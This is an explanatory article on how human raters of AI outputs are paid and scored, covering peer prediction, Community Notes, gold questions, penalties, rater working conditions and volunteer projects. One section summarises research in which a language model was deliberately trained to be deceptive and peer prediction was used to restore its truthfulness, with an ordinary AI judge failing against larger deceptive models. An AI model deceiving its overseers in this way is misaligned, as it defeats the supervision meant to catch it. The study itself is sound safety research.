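If raters got one point for each match, always answering "fine" would score 1.00, while answering honestly would score 0.70. Under the corrected rule, always answering "fine" scores zero. Reversing every answer would score the same as answering honestly, but raters would have to coordinate to do it and would gain nothing.

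Blanket answers are still an equilibrium, though a poor one. If one rater always says "fine", the other scores zero on average whatever they do, so reading the items doesn't improve their score. Shnayder and colleagues note that any rule based only on comparing raters' reports has at least one equilibrium in which the reports contain no information.

### Where the correction fails

The guarantee holds only if raters care about nothing except points and don't know which items will earn the reward and which the deduction. The items must also look alike in advance. Most importantly, when one rater has a particular impression of an item, other raters must be more likely to share it, and that impression must be the rater's best clue to how others will answer.

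This last condition fails for the rater who likes unrhymed poems and knows that most people don't. If the project shuffles the poems so that the favourite is equally often on the left and the right, chance agreement is 50%, and the corrected rule subtracts about 50 points from each total. Answering honestly then earns the rater 12 points instead of 62, and following the crowd earns 20 instead of 70. The gap is still eight points, but it is now larger relative to the totals. So the correction discourages people from answering without looking, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to hide a minority opinion.

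Rating scales cause another problem, because with more than two possible answers the rule works only if one rater's answer makes every different answer from another rater less likely. On a five-point scale, a rater who gives a 2 can expect others to give a 1 or a 3 quite often, so raters can score more by merging neighbouring grades. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. They designed a rule that also rewards near matches, under which no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty, though merging grades could still score as much.

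*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) raises a more basic objection, that raters may agree on something easy to see that has nothing to do with quality. When they compare chatbot answers, this could be length. If everyone picks the longer answer and the answers are shown in random order, raters always match on the same item and match half the time on different items. Their score is the difference, 0.5, while honest raters who agree with each other 70% of the time score only 0.2. Raters can start doing this without conspiring, just by noticing what tends to score. The paper suggests checking a random sample of reports against known answers, as many paid platforms already do.

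### Other tests

Gao and colleagues describe an experiment that turned out better than the one with the clown, a 2012 survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. The survey used the Bayesian truth serum, a version of peer prediction that also asks people to predict others' answers and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. Psychologists who had this incentive admitted to more bad practice than a control group did. Under this rule, an answer that few people give can still earn a reward if everyone expected it to be even rarer, so people with minority views should fare better than they would if rewarded for plain agreement.

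In a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues, people did not settle into uninformative answers either. Shnayder and colleagues point out that the task had many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate without talking. Raters choosing between two chatbot answers have only two options, so they may find it easier to coordinate. A 2020 study tested peer prediction for long-range forecasting. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) found its evidence unconvincing, because the Mechanical Turk workers in every group, whatever their incentives, forecast worse on average than random guessing.

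### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have recently begun to use peer prediction on AI models, which often answer questions that people can't easily check. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer the same question. Another model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how likely one of these answers is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

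score = log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the model whose answer the expert is predicting. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source earns log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that a model that knows the truth helps to predict both the correct answers and the likely mistakes of others, while a misleading answer helps less.

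Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to be deceptive. They then retrained it towards answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, whereas an ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when it assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

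The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that all the models share the same background beliefs about which answers are likely. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and show that a large and varied group of models can approximately replace it. Their training test measured accuracy on questions with right answers, so it does not show how the method would affect an unusual taste in poems. Their result still makes peer prediction look more promising for models answering factual questions than it did for people reporting their sweets.

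### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is probably the largest public system that rewards raters for agreement. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Community Notes had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to the non-profit ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), although activity had been roughly flat for two years.

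A majority isn't enough to publish a note. X requires support from people with different points of view, which its software works out from their past ratings. In the version that Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe, the software treats each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as a sum:

rating = μ + hᵤ + iₙ + fᵤgₙ

Here μ is the average rating, hᵤ is how generous rater u generally is, fᵤgₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and iₙ is the helpfulness left after the other terms are accounted for. A note appears publicly if iₙ is at least 0.4. Suppose that μ is 0.5, everyone is equally generous, and the pool has two camps with viewpoints +1 and −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, then iₙ = 0 and gₙ = 0.5 fit the ratings exactly. The note stays hidden even if the first camp makes up 80% of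 the pool.

In September 2022, the platform introduced a score called Rating Impact. It rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. The explainer *Community Notes by X* says that the software calculates the results twice. The software appears to leave people out of the second, decisive round if fewer than about two-thirds of their ratings match the outcome.

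Contributors can't just copy a published verdict. According to X's documentation on *contributor scores*, a rating normally counts towards the score only if the contributor makes it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first receives a status. Contributors still have a reason to predict the verdict, and to avoid notes that may never get one. Raters reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), and ratings on the rest earn no points.

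Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of both behaviours around the start of October 2022. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained seemed to move towards the centre. In a fixed group of 1,202 contributors, the correlation between how well a note suited a person's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Members of the smaller camp also moved away from controversial topics, as the share of their ratings that went to notes on those topics fell by about 7.5 percentage points relative to the share for other contributors.

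This is what the conformity example predicts, and the 1,202 contributors are especially useful because newcomers can't explain a change among them. But at the same time, the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note and began to show notes to everyone in the United States, and Elon Musk bought the company later in October. The viewpoint scores are also relative, so a person's score can shift when other people's ratings change. The software's errors in fitting the ratings also more than doubled after the change, which by itself could weaken the correlation. A pool that had only become more conformist should be easier to predict, unless contributors were guessing badly at the outcome.

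*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) seems to offer evidence against conformity. It finds that after a note appears publicly, raters who usually think like the note's author become more favourable to it, and those who usually don't become less so. If raters just followed the visible verdict, both groups should have moved towards it. But by then their ratings generally no longer count towards Rating Impact, so they have nothing to gain by conforming. The result therefore counts against a general urge to follow the crowd, but not against conformity for the sake of a score. It may even show how contributors rate when disagreeing can't lower their score.

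Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent, instead of rewarding agreement. Their method estimates how each person would rate each note, given their viewpoint and usual generosity, and gives people more weight when their actual ratings stay close to the estimate. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. In tests on past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. But the method could reward a different shortcut, because a contributor who rates every note along party lines without reading it is also extremely consistent.

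The quality of these ratings now also matters for AI. In 2025, X began letting AI models write notes, while human contributors still decide which ones to publish. Researchers working with the company have proposed training the models on contributors' ratings. A model trained this way would learn to write the kinds of notes that contributors rate highly, including any they rated highly because they expected others to do so.

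## Test questions and quality scores on paid platforms

Points for agreement measure raters only against each other. Companies that pay raters usually want a firmer standard, so they include gold questions, which have known answers, and ask reviewers to grade some of the other answers. They combine the results into a quality score, which they can use to decide who earns a bonus, who gets more work and who loses access to the platform.

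### From a check to a pay packet

Checks on raters often start before the first paid item. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes how people who commission labelling work choose workers through entry requirements and trial tasks, then verify the work. Once raters start work, unmarked gold questions are mixed in with the ordinary items, like the test posts in Stack Overflow's review queues, and reviewers read some of the rest. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes projects for OpenAI that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others.

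Raters who score poorly can lose their income. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. According to the union, the firms that supply raters to AI companies often use automated systems to flag people who miss targets, and may suspend them until they pass a new test. In the survey, 31% of workers had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on a Business Insider investigation that found spreadsheets in which Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, sorted workers into "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Some entries recorded that a worker had been banned by mistake.

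A platform that tests raters on only a few questions is likely to misjudge some of them. Suppose raters must get at least 16 of 20 gold questions right. The careful rater from the earlier example, who is right 85% of the time, will fail about one time in six through bad luck. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, the same rater fails about one time in fifteen. The hasty rater, who is right 55% of the time, passes the short test about one time in fifty and almost never passes the long one.

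### How large a penalty has to be

The alternative to a pass mark is to deduct points for each error. The careful rater completes 40 comparisons an hour and the hasty one 240. Let a correct answer earn one point and an error cost k points. If the project checks every item, the hourly scores are

careful: 40 × (0.85 − 0.15k) = 34 − 6k

hasty: 240 × (0.55 − 0.45k) = 132 − 108k

Care pays better when

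34 − 6k > 132 − 108k

102k > 98

k > 0.96

Deducting about one point per error is therefore enough. But a project that could check every item would already have all the answers. Suppose it checks one item in ten, chosen at random, and gives a point for each of the rest whatever the rater says. Then

careful: 40 × [0.9 + 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.15k)] = 39.4 − 0.6k

hasty: 240 × [0.9 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45k)] = 229.2 − 10.8k

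Careful rating now earns more points only if 10.2k > 189.8, so the penalty k has to exceed about 18.6. In general, if the project checks a share c of the items, the penalty has to exceed 1.96/c − 1. That is about 38 points if it checks one item in twenty and about 195 if it checks one in a hundred.

Careful raters also lose points under a penalty that large. With k set at 19, a careful rater earns 40 points in an hour with no detected errors, 20 with one and zero with two. The careful rater will have at least one detected error in 45% of hours and two or more in about one hour in eight. The careful rater still averages 28 points an hour, against 24 for the hasty one, who has about eleven detected errors an hour. But that average may not reassure raters who need steady pay to cover their rent.

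### Raters who adjust to the checks

Real raters can choose from more than two levels of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), written by overlapping teams, model a rater who sees how the company pays and then picks any level of effort. Both build on the principal-agent theory that Holmstrom and Milgrom used. In the basic version, the rater judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. A higher η takes more effort. The company can't see η, so it inspects n items and pays a bonus if the results are good enough.

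If a rater's effort never changed and their true quality was above the pass mark, their chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of checks grew. But raters can also work out that more checks make the bonus safer, and relax. In the earlier example, moving from 20 gold questions to 100 cuts the careful rater's risk of failing from 17% to about 7%. If that rater lets their accuracy slip from 85% to 83%, the risk returns to roughly where it was. As the company adds more checks, the rater's best choice of accuracy falls towards the pass mark.

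The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort where it wants it. The rater then works close to the new mark and sometimes misses the bonus. Both papers prove that the risk of missing it therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If the risk is 10% with 25 checks, it would still be about 4% with 100, whereas an exponential decline would bring it down to 0.01%.

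The company cares about this risk because most people dislike uncertain pay and will want more money to accept it. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a single check would be enough, provided enough money depended on it. The penalty calculation was based on that assumption, so a rare check with a huge deduction looked as good as frequent checks with a small one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also look at pay that rises steadily with the share of checks a rater passes. Without a pass mark, raters have no threshold to aim just above, and the company's loss from not seeing effort falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. But Liu, Cai and colleagues note that this scheme gives the company less control over how much effort each rater chooses. These are proofs about idealised raters, and neither team tested whether people on real platforms put in less effort when checks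 become more frequent.

### Choosing the gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two practical criteria for gold questions from the theory. Almost everyone should accept the answer, because a wrong answer to a toss-up doesn't show whether the rater made an effort. The question should also look like the ordinary items, or raters could save their effort for the tests.

To find such questions cheaply, they suggest using an existing reward model to estimate, for each pair of answers, the chance that people prefer one to the other. The project keeps the pairs with estimates closest to 0% or 100%, and human experts can then review them. In most of six public preference datasets, the answer the model rated higher matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates.

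Researchers tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of replies to risky requests and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which reply to select, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the seven ordinary questions.

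| Type of gold question | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But the two methods differ by less than a third of one answer per person, since each mistake on the seven ordinary items counts for 14 points. The experiment also can't show that gold questions make anyone more careful, because it had no group without a bonus and compared people who passed with people who failed. Some of those who failed may simply have been worse at the task.

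The first criterion conflicts with the purpose of the check, because people can get obvious items right in a hurry. Easy gold questions will catch somebody who clicks at random but are much less effective against somebody who rushes. If the careful rater is wrong on 2% of gold questions and the hasty one on 10%, the penalty needed when one item in ten is a check rises from about 19 points to about 85. Letting a reward model choose the gold questions adds another risk. If the model has learned to favour long answers, some of its most confident picks may be based on length, and the project will then give bonuses to raters who also favour long answers.

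### Medical images and contests that reward accuracy

Scoring raters against known answers works best where experts can determine the correct answer. Centaur Labs, an American company, runs a phone app called DiagnosUs in which anyone can compete to label medical images. The contests have the leaderboards and cash prizes that caused trouble elsewhere, but they rank people by accuracy.

*Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, which used the app to classify white blood cells, explains that each contest mixes images with known answers among unlabelled ones. The known images give players feedback and let the company track how well each player performs. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, players outlined affected skin on photographs, starting with eight training images. For each, they read a dermatologist's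 description of what to look for, drew an outline, and then saw the expert's outline and their own accuracy score. They then entered 24-hour competitions, which required them to finish 200 images each and awarded cash prizes based on performance.

The app can also collect many judgements quickly. For *How one block of trials influences the next*, it ran 24 contests on telling skin cancer from harmless moles, and 803 people made more than 300,000 judgements in six days.

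The best evidence of quality comes from lung ultrasound, where players looked for B-lines, streaks that indicate fluid in the lungs. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, players saw the expert label after each answer or, if the clip had none, any consensus so far among the most accurate players. The clips came in random order so that nobody could predict which would count towards the score. An unlabelled clip received a label when enough of the top players agreed. In the study's preprint, *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), these labels matched the consensus of a group of experts better than individual experts did. Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation*, reached a similar conclusion for the harder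 task of marking exactly where the lines are.

Jin and two of the co-authors work for Centaur Labs, so the company has an interest in the result. The study also compares one expert with a pooled verdict from selected players, which is weak evidence of how carefully the average player looked. Still, the pooled verdict would probably have been bad if most players had been gaming the contest. Selection is also part of the scheme, since the company tracks accuracy on labelled clips and can give little or no weight to people who rush.

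*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* describes another success, in which South Korean students used a game with points and a leaderboard to pick out blood cells infected with malaria. After three hours of training, they were about as accurate as experts. The paper warns that crowds may become less useful as tasks get more complex, since some scans take years of training to read.

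Known answers can also change how people judge. The skin cancer contests varied the share of images showing cancer (20% or 50%) and whether players got feedback, and both had effects that persisted into the next set of images. If most of a rating project's gold questions have the same kind of answer, raters could similarly learn to expect that answer everywhere.

### When the answer key is somebody's taste

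When a test question asks which of two condolence letters is better, the gold answer records the checker's opinion. Two experts may never agree on that question, whereas they can usually settle whether a lung ultrasound shows B-lines by looking again.

Liu, Wang and colleagues work out what this does to a check. If a share p of people would choose answer A, and the expert would choose it with probability pₑ, then the chance that a rater and the expert agree is

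½ + ½ × η × 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A and the expert has a 70% chance of choosing it too. A rater who judges every item carefully agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who tosses a coin. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes more than 400 checks.

Results on real datasets are much the same. The researchers calculated the best that any test could do on four of them, even with exact information about how people's preferences divide. On three, the test needed between 100 and 500 inspected items to separate fully careful raters from partly careless ones reasonably well. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its choices were clear. If someone completes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them every week. The researchers remark that a company that can afford this might as well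 have the expert do the rating, and would then need a way to assess the expert.

One proposed alternative is to show raters some items twice and count how often they repeat their choice. This measure doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. If a careful rater repeats a choice 90% of the time and someone choosing at random does so 50% of the time, 13 repeated items are enough to tell them apart with the same risk of error. In the model, raters who aren't trying answer at random, but a bonus for consistency would give them a reason to follow a fixed rule instead, such as picking the longer answer. Careful raters can also change their minds, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with ratings of the same chatbot greeting.

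Checking raters against the wrong standard does harm even when it still discourages rushing. The table uses the earlier penalty calculation, with one item in ten checked, and varies how often the gold answer matches the one the rater would choose with unlimited time.

| Gold answers that match the rater's considered view | Penalty needed for care to pay | Careful rater's points an hour at that penalty |
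|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| 70% | 18.8 | 11.4 |

The penalty hardly changes, so an organiser watching for haste might notice nothing wrong. But the careful rater in the bottom row earns well under half as much as the one in the top row for the same work. The score is the same whether the gold answers are mistaken or the rater has unusual but reasonable taste. Either way, the rater can earn more by working out what the checker thinks and recording that. If they can guess the checker's view as reliably as they can form their own, their score goes back up to 28 points. The company then gets the checker's opinion repeated by the rater, which looks like independent confirmation.

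Some companies try to make the standard explicit. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes professionals who write long lists of criteria for a good answer, because there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. Other workers then review the lists. Written criteria make grades easier to predict and dispute, but somebody still has to choose the criteria, and raters have a strong incentive to follow them literally.

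### What raters say about timers and scores

Raters complain most about time. One contractor on Google projects called the target time for each task ["the almighty driver"]. In the union's survey, 69% had jobs that set an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week.

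A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to judge whether a video broke the rules, though the video could be three hours long. By this account, someone who takes ten minutes is paid for five. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey, that would cut the real rate to $7.50. The time limit thus turns an hourly wage into a payment per task for anyone who needs longer, and it rewards haste just as a point per item does. A former worker on Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, told the union that a task expired without pay once its maximum time had passed. On another project, the worker had two hours to provoke an AI model into bad behaviour and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

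Quality scores are supposed to counteract this pressure, but few raters knew how theirs worked. Only 14% said the standards for staying in the job were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Raters can be suspended over a score they don't understand, without learning from it how to improve. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, so some of their errors would have had nothing to do with effort.

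Reviewers' grades also drew complaints. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, said that a reviewer without a business background had marked down one of their answers. According to the worker, managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and advised raters to raise their average by doing more good work. If that is typical, an unfair grade gives a rater a reason to choose tasks that are likely to score well.

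These are workers' own reports, gathered by a union that wants to organise them, and people with grievances may have been keener to answer. The survey also covers 28 employers with different rules, so its percentages don't describe any one platform. Communications Workers of America also found that people liked parts of the work, above all working remotely and having flexible hours. Journalists who worked on Outlier spoke well of it in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). One earned about $35 an hour and had recommended the work to classmates. Another, who graded chatbot replies against a list of criteria for $17 to $20 an hour, called the income "incredibly helpful". The article also mentions accusations that Outlier had failed to pay many workers for hours they had logged.

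Written evidence from at least one project shows that the company itself asked for speed. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes 2023 guidelines, obtained by Bloomberg, for people grading Google's chatbot Bard. The guidelines told raters to rely in some cases on what they already knew or a quick web search, and said a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. Raters who answered such questions in a few minutes were following instructions, so their speed should not be counted as gaming.

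Targets put more pressure on raters whose work is insecure. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters for Google, laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. A contractor told the union that the head of a rating project had warned at a meeting that people would lose their jobs unless they reduced their task times. Well-paid projects can also end suddenly. 科技迷M tells of a writer, under the name Katya, who joined a project through Mercor, another large supplier of experts for AI training. She had to install monitoring software, and managers cancelled the project within days. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, she took it and rated conversations until she had to sleep. She had no quota, but a rater in that position is probably less careful by the end of the night.

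### Spam and ratings by chatbot

Fabrication is better documented than haste. Futurism summarises internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about Bulba Experts, a programme meant to provide specialist help for Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of material labelled as spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model. Many of them were reportedly paid anyway. The documents are good evidence that the spam existed and that the company knew about it, but weaker evidence of its cause, because paying for unchecked submissions encourages this behaviour with or without a score.

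Since then, chatbots have become much better at producing work that looks acceptable. Mercor's contracts and the internal rules for OpenAI projects prohibit raters from using them, and Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI and shared what they presented as a letter of dismissal, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had needed "a little boost" in a job they got no joy from, and didn't mention a timer or a score.

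The evidence on how often this happens is hearsay. Another contractor told Cox that people use AI all the time, and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Neither OpenAI nor Mercor gave a number, and those caught are only part of the total.

When raters submit a chatbot's answers as their own, the client pays a person's rate for work that, by Lambert's estimate, an AI does for less than a hundredth of the price. The client may also be using the human labels to find its AI judges' mistakes, which a chatbot's answers will tend to hide. Gold questions offer little protection, because a capable chatbot will get most of the obvious ones right.

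Catching raters who use AI therefore depends on human reviewers, whose judgement is uncertain. Under the rules Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI detection software, which the rules describe as unreliable, and should go by the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. They also should not explain their suspicions to the rater, since that would help people hide their AI use. This secrecy is understandable, but an honest person who writes a bit like a chatbot has no way to answer the charge. One worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk made a similar complaint to the union about unexplained suspensions, saying "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

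Cox also spoke to someone who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, because they felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the models. This is a single anonymous account, and the person wasn't chasing a score. A stricter penalty might catch them sooner, but it wouldn't change their motive.

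## Four AI feedback projects that rewarded raters

Firms that supply paid raters rarely explain how their quality scores work. Projects that recruit the public have to tell people what they can earn, so their scoring rules are easier to examine. OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for helping to build a chatbot, and Yupp paid small sums for comparing chatbot answers. AI Horde and the image company Midjourney let people who judged images use an image generator sooner or for longer. The operators of both complained publicly that people were automating their ratings.

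### OpenAssistant's deferred points

OpenAssistant's organisers needed example conversations to train an open alternative to ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers helped. They wrote about 153,000 messages in 35 languages, and the finished collection has 461,292 quality ratings. One volunteer might write an opening request and another reply as a good chatbot would. Others then labelled the replies for spam and quality, or ranked them from best to worst. The organisers used the rankings to filter the conversations and to train a reward model.

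OpenAssistant gave contributors points for every completed task, with more for harder tasks. The points counted towards levels and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues describe points and leaderboards as one of the main parts of the project's quality control, along with moderators who reviewed flagged messages. Nobody received money, but the description OpenAssistant published with its code promised "swag" (small gifts) to the top contributors.

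Many of the points came later and depended on other users. Someone who wrote a reply could earn extra points if others decided it wasn't spam and ranked it highly, or lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down.

This rule relies on the other volunteers to catch hasty replies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reply earns 4 points at once and 8 more if it ranks first, while a writer whose reply is marked as spam loses the original 4 points and another 4. A careful writer takes ten minutes over each reply and ranks first half the time, which earns 6 × (4 + 4) = 48 points an hour. A hasty writer takes two minutes, never ranks first, and has a share s of replies marked as spam. The hasty writer earns 30 × (4 − 8s) points an hour, which is less than 48 only if the other volunteers mark more than 30% of those replies as spam.

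People who ranked replies had less reason to be careful than people who wrote them, because a reply could win approval later but nobody voted on rankings. If a ranking earned only the points for completing it, someone who read four replies closely got the same as someone who put them in a random order. To guard against careless rankings, the project asked several people to rank the same replies and merged the results with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system that builds one overall order from the majority's choice between each pair.

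Points were clearly not the only thing that attracted volunteers to a task. Writing an opening request earned less than writing a reply, yet it was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which requests to use. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 were single requests still waiting in that lottery. A request can take seconds to write, so it might have earned more per minute than a reply. Many volunteers also said they enjoyed writing replies most, despite the effort.

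### The Trollboard and the power users

Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective because there were far more users than moderators. It showed moderators whose work to check first, and they could then delete one message or everything a user had written.

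A list like this can also pick out the wrong people. If it counts total complaints, a volunteer with complaints about 1% of their 2,000 messages will rank above a troll with ten awful messages. Volunteers with unpopular opinions may collect down-votes too. Moderators could correct such mistakes by reading the messages, which an automatic penalty could not do.

Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with software that detects offensive language. The 3,422 deleted messages in their sample had an average obscenity score of about 2.0%, compared with 0.6% for the 71,359 that remained. The difference suggests that moderation removed some of the worst messages, but it doesn't show whether people ranked the others carefully.

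A small group of power users supplied a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the collection may over-represent these users' values, and that some people may have entered material automatically. The leaderboards may have encouraged both, but volunteer projects often depend on a few enthusiasts anyway. To earn more deferred points, writers had to please other contributors, who were an unusual group, at least among the 270 who answered a survey. About 89% were male, and their median age was 26.

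The reward model trained on the rankings gave mixed results. The researchers used it for RLHF on a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Compared with a similar model trained only to imitate example conversations, the resulting model scored higher on a chess-style rating of chat answers (1,068 against 979) but lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). OpenAI had reported more consistent gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's raters ranked replies written by the model in training. Careless ranking could have had a similar effect, and the results don't separate the two explanations.

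### AI Horde and LAION

AI Horde, originally called Stable Horde, is a free service in which volunteers lend their computers to generate AI images or text for other people. Its points, called kudos, move a user's requests up the queue. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky announced on 8 January 2023 that users could also earn kudos by rating images for LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training AI.

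LAION had used an aesthetic predictor, a small model that estimates how attractive people will find an image, to filter its huge collection of web images. The predictor does much the same job as a reward model, and it was trained on three datasets with only about 400,000 ratings in total. AI Horde users would add more by rating images from 1 to 10. They could also choose the best image when the service generated several from one request.

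The rule was close to a point per item. In posts from the first weeks, including dbzer0's *The image ratings are flooding in!*, the operator worried that somebody would write a script to submit random ratings. Kudos had no value outside the service, and people could use the service without them, but the operator had noticed that people "do strange things" to watch a number go up. The project therefore began storing how many images each rater had generated, so that researchers could later filter out suspicious accounts.

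About 192,000 ratings arrived in the first two weeks. The operator credited people's wish to support a common good and, in an earlier post, the kudos too. The kudos were there from the start, so it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much they contributed and how much the wish to help did.

The early ratings were also spread thinly across the images. Of about 113,000 rated images, 71,197 had only one rating. The project later said it wanted at least five per image, but only 84 images had reached that number after two weeks. Averaging five ratings limits the damage from one random score, but an image with only one rating has no other scores to offset it.

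dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* includes a report for May 2023, by which time people were submitting about 400,000 ratings a month. Some were still getting round the countermeasures and rating images automatically. The operator asked them to stop, and pointed out that anyone who wanted kudos could get more by asking for them in the project's chat group.

It is puzzling that anyone would write a script to collect kudos if they were free on request. Some people may not have known this, or may have preferred writing a script to asking a stranger. Others may have enjoyed beating the system or wanted to damage the data, since the operator accused them of trying to "poison the dataset". Removing the kudos would have deterred only the people who wanted them.

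When AI Horde published the ratings, it acknowledged that some might be random or malicious, but expected the many valid ones to outweigh them. It invited readers to report users who seemed to be faking ratings. Each rating came with details about the rater, including the age of the account, the software used, the number of images generated, the number of captchas failed, and whether a moderator had checked that user's ratings by hand.

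A high kudos balance was also treated as a sign that a rater was trustworthy, because it suggested they had helped the service. But people could also earn kudos by rating, so a script that got past the checks would look more trustworthy with every fake rating unless its owner spent the kudos. The number of images a rater had generated was a better clue, because rating didn't increase it.

### Midjourney's free hours

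Midjourney sells subscriptions to its image generator, and subscribers can run short of fast processing time. On the *Earn Free Hours* page, they could win more by clicking the image they preferred in each pair. The top 2,000 raters each day earned one free hour. Midjourney told raters to follow their personal preference, so they could hardly give a wrong answer.

A daily ranking with 2,000 equal prizes rewards raters only for rating enough pairs to place in the top 2,000. The rater in 2,000th place wins an hour, the same as the rater in first, and the next one wins nothing. Raters can't know how many pairs will be enough, because that depends on how many everyone else rates. If scripts take 1,000 of the places, honest raters have to compete for the remaining 1,000 and rate more pairs to win one.

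gwern, a writer known for long technical essays, reported making 5,445 comparisons in about a week, or nearly 800 a day, and finding it easy to get into the daily top group. A day's comparisons would take about 52 minutes at four seconds each, or 13 minutes at one second each. A person who clicked without looking could therefore earn the hour about four times as fast as one who glanced at both images, even without a script.

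Midjourney later stopped the reward because of "extensive automation / abuse", according to its announcement, *Halting free-gpu rewards*. The company said a large group, "perhaps as much as 50%", seemed to be abusing the scheme for free hours, and that this had begun to hurt its systems. The figure is a rough guess and does not measure how many ratings were false. Midjourney did not say whether it meant half of the raters, the ratings or the free hours, and these could be very different, since a few scripts can produce most of the ratings. Some of the abuse may also have come from people whose scripts picked images they would have liked anyway.

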